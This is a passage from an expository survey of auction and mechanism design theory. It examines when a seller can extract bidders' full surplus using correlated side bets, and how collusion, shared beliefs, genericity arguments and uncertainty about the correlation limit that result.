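The theorem also assumes that bidders act alone. At r = 0.01, two high bidders who report truthfully pay 12.50 each on the side bets and gain nothing from the object. If they agree to report 1, each receives 12.25 and one of them buys the object for 1. The agreement raises their combined payoff by about 50.5, even though neither could gain by lying alone.

Laffont and Martimort worked out the best response to such agreements in their public-good model. The two people first accept the government's scheme. An outside party then proposes a side contract, which tells them what to report and moves money between them. If either refuses it, they play separately. Because neither knows the other's valuation, the side contract must also give them reasons to be honest with the outside party. Laffont and Martimort prove that the government loses nothing by considering only schemes under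 which the outside party can do no better than to change nothing.

A pair with high valuations must then not gain if one of them reports low, and a pair with one high and one low valuation must not gain if both report low. Those constraints rule out the huge charges for two high reports and the huge rewards for two low ones. If the correlation is positive but weak, people with high valuations keep a rent, and the government provides less than the efficient amount. As the correlation goes to zero, the outcome moves smoothly to the one under independence, so collusion between two people removes the jump. Near perfect correlation, the government again comes close to the full-information outcome, because it provides nothing when the reports differ, and honest reports almost never differ.

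At zero correlation, collusion costs the government nothing, and a simple scheme makes the same true for the seller in the two-bidder example. Each bidder pays 0.75 if the reports agree. If they differ, the high bidder gets the object and pays 1.75, and the low bidder receives 0.25. The seller collects 1.5 whatever the bidders report. A low bidder expects a gain of zero, and a high bidder expects 0.25 whether lying or telling the truth. Colluding bidders cannot change their total payment, and honest reports already give the object to whoever values it most, so they gain nothing by colluding.

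In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) turn this idea, which they call "selling the firm to the coalition", into a general method. They replace the original payments with new ones that have the same expected value for every type and every report but give the seller a constant payoff.

With two bidders and correlated values, the method fails. The side bets charge both bidders when both report 2, which is impossible if their total payment is fixed. In the two-bidder example, the largest total the seller can fix while still selling efficiently is 1.5 − r/2, which falls as the correlation rises. Che and Kim explain the failure by counting payments and equations. With two agents of two types each, the seller chooses eight payments but must satisfy twelve equations. With a third agent of three types, there are 36 payments and 29 equations. The seller can then pass one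 agent's penalty on to others without distorting their incentives.

Che and Kim prove that the method works for almost all distributions with three or more risk-neutral agents. If there are exactly three, at least one must have more than two types. The seller can then take the whole surplus even if all the agents collude, so the jump at independence returns.

This only partly answers Laffont and Martimort. Che and Kim's coalition forms after everyone has agreed to take part, so it cannot organise a boycott. When types are correlated, their method also does not stop two members of a larger group from colluding, and they accept that Laffont and Martimort's point still holds there. They assume that agents are risk neutral and face no limit on losses, so a cap on payments would be as much of a problem as in the original theorem.

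### Finding out the rival's value

Cremer and McLean take bidders' beliefs as given, but large bets give bidders a reason to pay for better information. In the dominant-strategy version of the two-bidder auction, learning the rival's value helps only a bidder who has not yet joined, who can stay out if it is high. At r = 0.01, that knowledge is worth 6.2 to a low bidder and 6.3 to a high one.

Suppose learning the rival's value costs c. To keep bidders from learning it, the seller must hold the charge to 2c/(1 + r) or less, which has the same effect as the cap K. If c = 0.5, revenue at r = 0.01 is again about 1.52, and the gain from this auction vanishes as r goes to zero.

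Bikhchandani (2010), in *Information acquisition and full surplus extraction*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which bets can still extract the full surplus when agents can investigate one another. No such bets exist if the signal an agent can acquire spans the other agents' types, or roughly, if it is rich enough to tell those types apart. But they do exist if the seller also asks all agents to report what they have learned, which makes the findings part of their types. Information gathering therefore defeats simple bets that don't use these reports, but it does not by itself show that the seller's best revenue is continuous. In a passage quoted by Arya and colleagues, Cremer and McLean write that information costs "may result in less profitable but vastly simpler auctions being used in practice".

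The number of participants also matters. Larionov (2022), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, reports joint work on agents who can investigate something that affects everyone, such as the size of an oil field. The designer arranges signals so that each one alone tells an agent nothing, but any two together reveal the truth. With four or more agents, the designer can implement any rule at no information cost, because it can detect a single liar from the other agents' reports. Three agents are enough if the designer can also use payments. Full extraction is impossible in a trade between one buyer and one seller under a standard model of information costs.

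### Payments that depend only on bids

Amarante rejects a different assumption, that the seller can make payments depend on everything a bidder knows. In first-price, second-price and other familiar auctions, payments depend only on the bids. Cremer and McLean's bidders also choose a bet. Two bidders with the same value but different beliefs about their rivals might bid the same amount but would choose different bets.

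Amarante proves that when payments depend only on bids, full extraction requires each value to correspond to exactly one type. If the number of possible values is finite, the type distributions that meet this requirement form a negligible set. Full extraction then fails in a large class of auctions, no matter how strong the correlation is or how much bidders can afford to lose.

This restriction lowers revenue but does not remove the jump. In the two-bidder example, a bidder's value determines their belief, so a seller who can use only bids can still make the side bets.

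## When two bidders share a belief but not a value

In the two-bidder example, the seller can also infer a bidder's value from their belief. Only a bidder with value 1 assigns a probability as low as (1 − r)/2 to the rival having a high value. Neeman showed that every scheme for extracting the full surplus relies on this link between belief and value.

Beliefs determine preferences if any two types of a bidder with the same belief about the other bidders also have the same value. Heifetz and Neeman's formal definition allows exceptions that occur with probability zero. Two types with the same value may still have different beliefs.

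Side bets can separate two types only if their beliefs differ, because the expected cost of a bet depends on the probabilities the bidder gives to each outcome, not on the bidder's own value. Two types with the same belief expect the same cost from every bet, so making the bet larger can't separate them.

Neeman breaks extraction into two steps. First, a bidder's choice among the side bets reveals the belief at no cost to the bidder. Second, if the belief determines the value, the seller can infer the value and charge it. Otherwise the seller faces the ordinary problem of selling to a bidder whose value is unknown.

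Earlier models assumed the property without stating it. A bidder's type was just their value, and bidders formed beliefs about each other by conditioning the joint distribution of values on their own. Different values therefore produced different beliefs, except by coincidence. Neeman objects that an outsider is normally unsure of both what a person wants and what they believe, and that economists have traditionally treated the two as separate.

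### A high bidder with a low bidder's belief

Suppose the object is a painting, and each bidder has a private impression of the market, which is good or bad with equal probability. The two impressions agree with probability (1 + r)/2. A bidder with a good impression is an optimist and values the painting at 2. A bidder with a bad impression is usually a pessimist and values it at 1, but with probability e is sentimental and values it at 2 for a reason unrelated to the market, such as a family connection to the house in the painting. The sentimental bidder has the same beliefs as a pessimist. With e = 0, this is the original example. Neeman describes the same method of building such types and credits it to Bergemann and Morris. With a small probability, the method replaces a type's value with a randomly chosen one and leaves its belief unchanged.

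Let r = 0.5 and e = 0.2, so half of bidders are optimists, 40% are pessimists and 10% are sentimental. Both values are 1 with probability 0.24, so the expected surplus is 1.76. The seller uses the average-price rule and adds a side bet in which each bidder pays 0.15 if the rival reports 2 and receives 0.10 if the rival reports 1.

| Type | Value | Chance that the rival has value 2 | Gain under the average-price rule | Expected result of the bet | Total |
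|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentimental | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The seller collects 1.70, and the sentimental bidders' rent accounts for the missing 0.06.

The seller cannot recover this rent with any other bet. A pessimist must at least break even overall. A sentimental bidder who poses as a pessimist pays the same on average and wins equally often, but values the object 1 more. If the object goes to the bidder who values it most, a pessimist wins only after meeting another pessimist (probability 0.6) and winning the coin toss, which happens with probability 0.3. The sentimental bidder must therefore keep at least 0.3. The seller could remove this rent by refusing to sell when both bidders report 1, but that would destroy 0.24 of surplus to save 0.06.

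For e up to one half, the loss is e(1 − e)(1 + r)/4. It grows with r because a sentimental bidder becomes surer of meeting a rival with a bad impression, which makes posing as a pessimist more profitable. This objection still applies when correlation is strong, whereas caps on losses and risk aversion matter mostly when it is weak. Bidders here are risk neutral, can afford to lose any amount and do not collude. But the loss shrinks as e falls, and at e = 0.01 it is below 0.004.

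In other settings the loss can be nearly total. Neeman adds a third type to the public-good problem, a person who values the good at 0 but holds the belief of someone who values it at 1. When both people hold that belief, their beliefs give no further clue about who wants the good, so each can leave the other to pay.

Neeman then lets the group grow, assuming that the cost rises at least in proportion to the group's size and that a person with any given belief could have any of the possible values, each with at least some minimum probability. As the group grows, the chance that any voluntary scheme covering its cost will provide the good falls to zero, even if people value the good at far more than it costs. Given everyone's beliefs, their values are independent. In a large group, most people's reports barely affect the decision, so they can claim to value the good at nothing and avoid paying.

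### Is the property exceptional?

A prior is a joint distribution of all bidders' types, and it determines each type's belief about the other bidders. Cremer and McLean show that the seller can extract the full surplus under almost every prior, but they take the number of types as fixed. Heifetz and Neeman reply that nothing in an actual auction fixes that number.

They require the family of possible priors to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. They do so because a seller who might hold either of two priors might also be unsure between them. If two models have no types in common, their average contains all the types of both, each with its original belief. Any pair of types that shares a belief but not a value in one model also appears in the average, with positive probability. The average therefore has the property only if both models have it. Cremer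 and McLean's family is not convex, because averaging two models with two types per bidder can give a model with four.

If the family were a solid triangle, the priors with the property would form one of its edges. A straight line from a point on that edge to a point elsewhere in the triangle leaves the edge at once, and a point drawn uniformly from the triangle lies on the edge with probability zero. The real family has infinitely many dimensions, where no uniform distribution exists, so Heifetz and Neeman use a substitute called shyness. A set is shy if some measure gives zero weight to the set and to every shifted copy of it. They prove that the priors allowing full extraction form a shy set whenever the family is convex and contains at least one prior without the property.

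Barelli (2009) argued for the same conclusion without averaging priors, provided the number of types is not fixed. Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found difficulties in Barelli's approach and proved that the property, under a revised definition, is typical in the topological sense. *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) proved that full extraction is also typical in that sense.

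### Two meanings of "typical"

The topological sense concerns closeness instead of volume. A set is open if each of its points has some room around it that also belongs to the set. It is dense if every point has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. A set is topologically typical if it contains the intersection of countably many sets, each both open and dense.

A topologically typical set can have length zero. To build one from the numbers between 0 and 1, we list all the fractions and put an interval of length 0.005 around the first, one of half that length around the second, and so on. Together the intervals form an open set, which is dense because there is a fraction near every number. Yet their total length is at most 0.01, so a number drawn uniformly at random lands in them at most 1% of the time. If we repeat this with shorter and shorter intervals, so that their total length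 shrinks toward zero, the numbers covered every time form such a set.

In the painting example, the seller falls 0.06 short of extracting the full surplus. Suppose that when both bidders have bad impressions, their values have a correlation of 0.01 rather than zero. A sentimental bidder's belief then differs slightly from a pessimist's, and the seller can take the whole surplus by also asking bidders for their impressions and making them bet on the rival's type. Each bidder pays about 32 if the rival is sentimental, pays 0.12 if the rival is an optimist, and receives about 8 if the rival is a pessimist. Priors that allow full extraction therefore lie arbitrarily close to one that doesn't, although the set of such priors has zero volume.

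Heifetz and Neeman accept that these priors are dense. They conclude that the share of the surplus a seller can extract is discontinuous at almost every prior, as they define "almost". The jump at independence is one example.

### What survives a small change in the prior

To prove their 2013 result, Chen and Xiong show that near-full extraction withstands small errors about the prior. They use a second-price auction with an added fee that depends only on the rivals' values. Truth is a dominant strategy in it, so bidders do not change their reports when the prior changes. The proof then has three steps:

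1. A bidder's gain in the second-price auction is their value minus the highest rival value, or zero if that is negative. This changes continuously with the values, and so does the fee. Each type's expected gain therefore changes continuously with its value and belief.
2. Suppose that at some prior nearly all types expect a gain strictly between 0 and ε. Types sufficiently close to these also expect a gain between 0 and ε.
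3. A nearby prior puts nearly all its probability on such types, so the same auction, with no adjustment, still takes almost everything.

So for every ε, the priors at which some auction of this kind succeeds form an open set. The set is also dense, because priors with finitely many types and linearly independent beliefs lie arbitrarily close to every prior.

In their *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* (2013), Chen and Xiong measure closeness by the Prohorov distance. Two priors are within β of each other if the probability either one assigns to any event is at most β more than the probability the other assigns to that event and everything within β of it. A prior therefore moves only a short distance if a little probability moves anywhere, or if everyone's values and beliefs shift slightly. These beliefs include beliefs about others' beliefs and so on,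 with less weight on each further level.

The supplement also shows that the conclusion reverses under a stricter distance, total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any one event, so it treats a value of 2 and a value of 2.0001 as unrelated. Chen and Xiong take a small model in which one bidder has value 0 and the other has value 1 or ½ with equal chance. The second bidder has the same belief either way, since the first has only one type. An auction that took nearly all the surplus in this model would have to leave the second bidder more than ¼ when its value is 1, which contradicts taking nearly all the surplus. Adding a tiny share of this model to any prior therefore rules out full extraction, and full extraction remains impossible after any further change that is sufficiently small in total variation. Under this distance, full extraction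 is not typical even in the topological sense.

The size of the neighbourhood in which the auction keeps working depends on the bets, and the theorem gives no general formula for it. In the original two-bidder example, suppose the seller pays each bidder 0.01 on top of the usual side bets. With bets designed for r = 0.5, both types are still willing to join if the true r is anywhere between 0.42 and about 0.526. With bets designed for r = 0.01, the range is only about 0.0092 to 0.0108.

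At a nearby prior, some types may keep a large rent, or expect a loss and stay away, as long as they are rare. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, point out that this standard is weaker than McAfee and Reny's, which limits the rent of every type. They add that the method needs a seller who can exclude people, so it does not work for a public good that everyone can use.

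Heifetz and Neeman conjectured that a fixed optimal auction would be fragile. In their illustration, an auction takes the full surplus of a bidder with value 2, so the bidder would stay out if the value were slightly lower. Chen and Xiong avoid this by leaving almost every type a small positive gain. Their theorem therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns auctions that take as much as possible.

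Heifetz and Neeman also conjectured that if the seller accepts all but a small share of the surplus, the priors that allow this do not form a shy set, and neither do the priors that rule it out. Chen and Xiong's theorem supports the first half of the conjecture, because the priors that allow it include a nonempty open set, which is never shy.

### Beliefs that come from information

Gizatulina and Hellwig instead hold the set of types fixed and ask which belief functions, the rules that assign a belief to each type, allow full extraction. In *Beliefs, payoffs, information* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2014), they show that beliefs typically, in the topological sense, determine preferences when types have finitely many dimensions. An earlier version, *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information*, requires that beliefs come from conditioning on the available information and that they concern a sufficiently rich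 set of objects.

If types lie along a line, a continuous belief function traces a curve through the space of possible beliefs. Two types share a belief only where the curve meets itself. If the space has at least three dimensions, an arbitrarily small change to the function can remove every such point, but in two dimensions some crossings survive all small changes. The 2017 paper's result for McAfee and Reny's stronger condition requires infinitely many dimensions, which the space of beliefs has when rivals have infinitely many types.

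In the painting example, a small change to the belief function makes sentimental bidders' beliefs differ slightly from a pessimist's. Averaging in another model, as Heifetz and Neeman do, leaves the shared belief in place. The two sides therefore disagree about which small changes to a model are relevant, which is not a purely mathematical question.

### What this means for an actual seller

Neither sense of "typical" gives the probability that a particular group of bidders will have the property. Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but they attribute this to the seller not knowing how bidders' beliefs depend on their types. In *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications*, Jehiel and Mierendorff (2021) similarly suggest that mechanisms that elicit beliefs are uncommon because designers rarely know how beliefs relate to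 values. They add that types could easily share a belief in a model with a richer variety of bidders.

Bets earn the seller less when two bidders share a belief but not a value, but they still help. In the painting example, the average-price rule alone earns 1.6, and the best bets raise this to 1.70 out of 1.76. To design those bets, the seller has to know how many bidders are sentimental. A seller who overlooks them would use the original example's bets for r = 0.5. Optimists and pessimists would then each expect to lose 0.0375 by taking part, and only the sentimental bidders would want to join.

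## When the seller knows the correlation only roughly

### Bets for the wrong correlation

The side bets in the two-bidder example are calculated for one exact value of r. A seller who has to estimate r will get it slightly wrong. Suppose the seller thinks r is 0.1, so each bidder pays 1.24 if the rival reports 2 and receives 1.01 if the rival reports 1. The bidders know the true r. The table shows each type's expected total gain from the average-price rule and the bet.

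| True r | Low bidder | High bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.056 | +0.069 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | +0.056 | −0.069 |

If r is really 0.05, bidders with low values stay away, so the seller has no buyer in the 26% of cases where both values are low. If r is really 0.15, the seller loses everyone who would pay more than 1.

The seller could keep both types in the auction by paying each bidder 0.069 to take part. That costs about 0.14 for two bidders, out of the 0.225 that the bets were supposed to add. Bets designed for the whole range of possible correlations do somewhat better.

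### The best bets for a range

Suppose the seller knows only that r lies between a and b, where a > 0, and wants both types to take part for every r in that range. Each bidder pays A if the rival reports 2 and receives B if the rival reports 1.

- For the seller, the bets bring in A − B at every r. Each bidder's rival is high half the time whatever the correlation, so each bidder pays (A − B)/2 on average.
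- A low bidder takes part if ½(1 + r)·B − ½(1 − r)·A ≥ 0. This is hardest to satisfy at r = a, where it requires B ≥ A(1 − a)/(1 + a).
- A high bidder takes part if ½(1 + r)·A − ½(1 − r)·B ≤ (1 − r)/4. This is hardest to satisfy at r = b, where the bet costs the most and the rent is smallest.

At the best bets, both types just break even in their worst case. If a low bidder had something to spare at r = a, the seller could lower B, lower A by a smaller amount to keep the high bidder in, and earn more. Solving the two equations gives

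A = (1 + a)(1 − b)/(4(a + b)) and B = (1 − a)(1 − b)/(4(a + b)),

so revenue exceeds 1.5 by

A − B = a(1 − b)/(2(a + b)).

When a = b = r, this is (1 − r)/4, the whole rent.

| What the seller knows | Bidder pays if the rival reports 2 | Bidder receives if the rival reports 1 | Gain over 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 exactly | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.225 |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.106 |
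| 0.01 to 0.19 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| 0.005 to 0.015 | 12.37 | 12.25 | 0.123 |

The range from 0.005 to 0.015 is a tenth as wide as the range from 0.05 to 0.15, but the gain is almost the same. Dividing the formula through by a gives a gain of (1 − b)/(2(1 + b/a)), which depends almost entirely on the ratio of b to a when correlation is weak. Knowing r to within 0.01 is therefore nearly as good as knowing it exactly if r is about 0.1, but worthless if r is about 0.01.

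The gain falls to zero once the seller cannot rule out independence (r = 0). In that case, a low bidder faces even odds and accepts only if B is at least A, so the seller's earnings, A − B, cannot be positive.

The single bet earns 1.606 at every r from 0.05 to 0.15, and no menu that gives the two types different bets guarantees more over that range, as long as bidders report only their values and the higher value always wins. Myerson's version, for example, charges high bidders their full value and attaches the bet only to reports of 1. If the seller designs it for r = 0.05, both types still take part and report truthfully throughout the range. But low bidders, who break even at 0.05, profit from the bet at higher correlations, so revenue falls from 1.7375 at r = 0.05 to 1.606 at 0.1 and 1.475 at 0.15.

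The seller could also ask both bidders for r and fine them if their answers differ. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, but many matching false answers are too. The bidders may not know r exactly either.

### Sets of beliefs

In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo and colleagues work out the general version of this problem. Each type t has a set of possible beliefs, Π(t), instead of a single belief π(t). The seller offers a menu of fee schedules. Under every belief in its set, each type must do at least as well with its own schedule as with any other, and must not expect a loss under any of those beliefs. Their later paper calls the first requirement robust incentive compatibility. It reduces to the Bayesian requirement when every set contains one belief, and to the ex post requirement when every set contains all possible beliefs.

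The sets can represent the seller's ignorance or the bidders' own doubts. In a model that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, a person prefers one option to another only if it is better under every belief the person considers possible. A robust incentive compatible mechanism gives such a person no reason to lie.

Their main example of such sets is ε-contamination. The seller starts from a best guess π(t) and allows for every belief of the form

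(1 − ε)·π(t) + ε·π′,

where π′ can be any probability distribution at all. With ε = 0.05, for example, the guess carries 95% of the weight and the other 5% could go anywhere.

In the two-bidder example at r = 0.1, the range of probabilities that a low bidder might assign to a high rival extends up from 45% as ε grows, and a high bidder's range extends down from 55%. The two ranges meet at 50% when ε = 1/11, or about 9%. For general r they meet at ε = r/(1 + r), so at r = 0.01 the seller can tolerate only about 1% contamination.

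Lopomo and colleagues extend convex independence to sets of beliefs by requiring that no belief in one type's set be a weighted average of beliefs from the other types' sets. If this holds, the Cremer-McLean proof still works, except that the separating surface now passes between two sets instead of between a point and a set. The bet z(t) is exactly fair under one of type t's beliefs, fair or favourable under the rest, and losing under every belief of every other type. The seller then scales up the bet as before.

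The seller cannot extract the full surplus when one type's set of possible beliefs contains every other type's set. Suppose that type has a rent of 1 and every other type has a rent of 3. The type with a rent of 1 accepts a payment schedule only if the expected payment is at most 1 under every belief in its set. The other types' beliefs are all in that set, so they can take the same schedule and keep at least 2.

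If the best guesses satisfy convex independence, full extraction remains possible under a small enough contamination ε, but a large enough ε always rules it out. No single ε is small enough for every set of guesses, because the tolerance depends on how far apart the types' beliefs are. Lopomo and colleagues show that among all possible collections of belief sets, neither those that allow full extraction nor those that rule it out are typical, in either the topological or the measure-based sense. Chen and Xiong's finding that extraction is topologically typical therefore does not carry over to this setting.

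### What "full" extraction leaves behind

According to this theory, full extraction is possible in the two-bidder example whenever a is above zero, because the two types' sets then do not touch. But for the range from 0.05 to 0.15, the interval formula gives a gain of only 0.106, while the whole rent at r = 0.1 is 0.225.

The difference comes from the definition of full extraction. Lopomo and colleagues require each type's expected gain to be zero under at least one belief in its set, but allow it to be positive under the others. Myerson's version of the bets, designed for r = 0.05, meets this definition over the whole range because high bidders gain nothing at any r and low bidders gain nothing at r = 0.05. But at r = 0.15, low bidders keep 0.2375 each, and the seller earns 1.475, less than the average-price rule earns without bets.

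Requiring a zero gain under every belief would usually rule out bets. If a type's set of beliefs is rich enough, only a flat fee has the same expected cost under all of them, and other types with higher rents could take it too. The theorem therefore describes when the seller can still separate types with bets. It doesn't determine how much the seller earns if the true belief differs from the one at which the bet is fair.

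### A continuum of types

In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo and colleagues let the value be any number between 0 and 1 and reach a much worse result for the seller. For any ε above zero, ε-contamination can limit the seller to a single fee schedule for everyone.

The reason is that a type now has neighbours with almost the same belief. For any two types, let d be the largest difference between the probabilities their best guesses give to the same event. Their contaminated sets overlap once ε reaches d/(1 + d). With finitely many types, the smallest d is positive, so no sets overlap if ε is small enough. With a continuum of types whose beliefs change smoothly, d can be arbitrarily small, so some neighbours' sets overlap for every positive ε.

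Once two sets overlap, the seller loses the ability to tell the types apart:

1. Take a belief that both types might hold. The first type must find its own schedule at least as cheap as the second type's under this belief, and the second type must find the reverse. The two schedules therefore have the same expected cost.
2. This holds for every belief they share. If there are enough of these, two schedules can have equal expected costs under all of them only by being identical in every state.
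3. Each type's schedule is therefore the same as its neighbours', and neighbours link the whole interval from 0 to 1. Everyone gets the same schedule.

Lopomo and colleagues call beliefs fully overlapping if every type has a neighbourhood of types that all share such a rich set of beliefs. ε-contamination produces fully overlapping beliefs for every positive ε if the best guesses vary smoothly with type and assign zero probability to the same events.

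The same reasoning restricts the auction itself. Let u(t, s) = t·q(t, s) − p(t, s) be the payoff of a truthful bidder with value t when the others' types are s. Under fully overlapping beliefs, any robust incentive compatible mechanism must satisfy

u(t″, s) − u(t′, s) = ∫ q(t, s) dt, from t′ to t″, for every s.

In the textbook theory with independent values, a similar equation holds on average over s, which is why auctions with the same allocation earn the same expected revenue. Here the equation holds for every shared belief, and these beliefs vary enough that it must hold for each s separately.

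Suppose also that a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, for any given s. A bidder with value t″ who poses as a lower type t′ gets u(t′, s) + (t″ − t′)·q(t′, s). Reporting truthfully gives u(t′, s) plus the integral of q(·, s) from t′ to t″, which is at least (t″ − t′)·q(t′, s) because q never falls as t rises. The same argument rules out a gain from posing as a higher type. Any robust incentive compatible mechanism with this monotone property is therefore ex post incentive compatible. Bergemann and Morris reached ex post incentive compatibility by allowing every possible belief, whereas here an arbitrarily small set of beliefs around each best guess is enough.

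The first-price auction fails this test because the best bid depends on what rivals are likely to bid, and no single bid is best under every belief in the set. The second-price auction passes because bidding one's value is best under every belief.

A continuum of types causes the collapse only if beliefs also overlap. In one example from the paper, types up to ½ think a certain state has a probability slightly below one third, and types above ½ think it is slightly above two thirds. The seller can offer a bet that every type in the lower group likes and every type in the upper group dislikes, whatever their exact beliefs. This mechanism is robust incentive compatible but not ex post incentive compatible.

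In this paper, full extraction must leave a type with no surplus under every belief in its set. The weaker definition is equivalent when schedules vary continuously. Type t must not gain from any neighbour's schedule under any of its beliefs, and the neighbours' schedules approach its own, so its own schedule cannot give it a gain either. The seller can come arbitrarily close to full extraction if no type's possible belief is an average of other types' possible beliefs.

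### One schedule can still be a bet

A single schedule for all types doesn't have to be a flat fee. In the two-bidder example, the best bets for a range of correlations also use one schedule for both types, and truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. The seller can therefore still profit from correlation under ex post incentive compatibility. The remaining obstacle is participation, because the type with the lowest rent must be willing to accept the same bet under every belief it might hold.

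Lopomo and colleagues show that bets don't help the seller if beliefs fully overlap and the seller's belief about the states is one that the lowest-rent type might hold. In that case, no menu that keeps every type participating earns more than a flat fee equal to the lowest rent. The lowest-rent type accepts a schedule only if the expected payment is at most its rent under each of its beliefs, and the seller's belief is one of these.

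The two-bidder example has the same threshold. The seller thinks a bidder's rival is high with probability 50%. A low bidder's belief that the rival is high can range from (1 − b)/2 to (1 − a)/2, which includes 50% only if a is zero or less. In that case, the best flat fee is zero because the low bidder's rent is zero, and the seller again earns 1.5.

### Learning the correlation from past sales

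A seller who has seen the values in earlier auctions can narrow the range. In the two-bidder example, the share of past auctions in which the two values matched gives an estimate of r, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of auctions. If the estimate is 0.1, the seller needs about 1,500 auctions to narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.15 and collect the extra 0.106. If the estimate is 0.01, the seller needs about 150,000 auctions to get a range of 0.005 to 0.015, where the top is also three times the bottom.

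Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, proposed computing auctions in this way. They call the approach automated mechanism design because an optimisation program picks the rules for each case. Albert, Conitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, develop it for a single bidder whose value is correlated with an outside signal, such as the bids for the search keyword "shoes" in an auction for the keyword "Nike". The seller estimates the distribution and builds a set of distributions around the estimate that contains the true one with probability 1 − ε. The program searches for the rules that earn the most while being incentive compatible and acceptable to the bidder for every distribution in the set. Here ε is the probability that the set misses the true distribution, not the contamination share.

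The seller chooses ε, and a smaller value means a larger set and safer but less profitable bets. In the limit, the rules are ex post incentive compatible. Albert and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best such mechanism in polynomial time and that, if the correlation is strong enough, the number of samples needed for nearly full extraction grows only polynomially. With high probability, the mechanism does at least as well as any ex post mechanism, and in their simulations it does significantly better once there are enough samples. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Valuations from Samples* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to come within a given percentage of the optimal revenue.

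Better estimates of the correlation don't help with bidder types that share a belief. In *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015) computed the best revenue when bidders with different values hold the same belief about the signal. As more values share a belief, revenue quickly drops to what a simple reserve price earns.

### Putting the sample inside the bet

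Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, found that a seller may need far fewer samples if the bets depend on them directly. Their seller knows that the true distribution is one of m candidates, each of which would allow full extraction if the seller knew it to be true. The auction is a second-price auction plus a payment that depends on the rivals' bids and on k past value profiles. Full extraction under every candidate is possible with

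k = m − d + 1

samples, where d is the dimension of the space that the candidates span. In the worst case the method cannot work with fewer. If the candidates are linearly independent, then d = m, and one sample is enough.

In the two-bidder example, suppose r is either 0.05 or 0.15, and the seller has one past auction to go on. The bidders know which r is true but have not seen the sample. These bets extract everything in both cases:

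| Values in the past auction | Rival reports 2 | Rival reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | bidder receives 13.46 | bidder pays 13.46 |
| Differed | bidder pays 20.13 | bidder receives 19.63 |

One sample gives the seller almost no information about which r is true, since the values match 52.5% of the time in one case and 57.5% in the other. But the bidders know the odds for the true r, and the seller sets the payments so that they average to the right bet in either case. At r = 0.05, for instance, a bidder expects to pay 2.49 if the rival reports 2, which is the right bet for that correlation.

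Fu and colleagues show that the more obvious plan of guessing the distribution from the samples and running the auction designed for it can require far more samples than necessary. They construct two distributions in which the higher of two values goes slightly more often to bidder 1 or slightly more often to bidder 2. Telling them apart takes a number of samples inversely proportional to the square of this tilt. Without samples, any dominant-strategy auction that bidders would join under both distributions earns at most a fixed amount under at least one of them, even when the surplus is arbitrarily large. If the bets use one sample, the seller extracts the full surplus.

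They conclude that critics who find the Cremer-McLean result unrealistic should look at the bidders' exact knowledge and the interim participation constraint, because the seller's exact knowledge may not be the main reason. The two-bidder example gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. The payments are about sixteen times as large as when the seller knows that r is 0.1. If r is in fact 0.1, halfway between the two candidates, a high bidder expects to lose 0.042 and does not take part.

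Adding 0.1 as a third candidate raises the requirement to two samples, and each further candidate adds one more. With k samples, the average payment is a polynomial in r of degree at most k, while the exact bet has r in the denominator, so the two can be equal at no more than k + 1 values of r. A polynomial of high enough degree can still approximate the exact bet closely over a range of r that stays away from zero.

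No finite number of samples is enough for every correlation r near zero. Under any fixed rule of this kind, expected payments change continuously with r, so if bidders take part at correlations arbitrarily close to zero, they also take part at r = 0. The rule earns at most 1.5 there, so it earns barely more than 1.5 at correlations close enough to zero, where the surplus is nearly 1.75.

*Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) proves a general version of this for one bidder and an outside signal, even if the bidder can also report the distribution. It assumes an infinite sequence of possible distributions that converges to independence, with a limiting belief that is an average of beliefs in the sequence. No mechanism can then guarantee noticeably more than the best revenue under independence, whatever finite number of samples it uses. In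 the paper's example, the value is 1 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. The seller can earn at most 1 if the signal is independent of the value, but can earn the full surplus of 5/3 if the two are correlated in a known way. With n types, a seller who knows the distribution can earn about (n + 1)/2 times what any mechanism guarantees over the sequence.

Albert and colleagues object that Fu's result makes the problem look too easy, because it does not depend on the strength of the correlation and any practical seller faces infinitely many possible distributions. They also prove that if full extraction is possible under some distribution, a single mechanism nearly achieves it under every sufficiently close distribution. Past sales are therefore useful when the correlation is strong but nearly useless when it may be arbitrarily weak.

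### Ambiguity on purpose

A seller can also use uncertainty against the bidders. Suppose bidders are ambiguity averse in the maxmin sense, meaning they judge each option by its lowest expected payoff over all the possibilities they consider. The seller commits to one of several payment rules and tells the bidders the possible rules but not which one applies.

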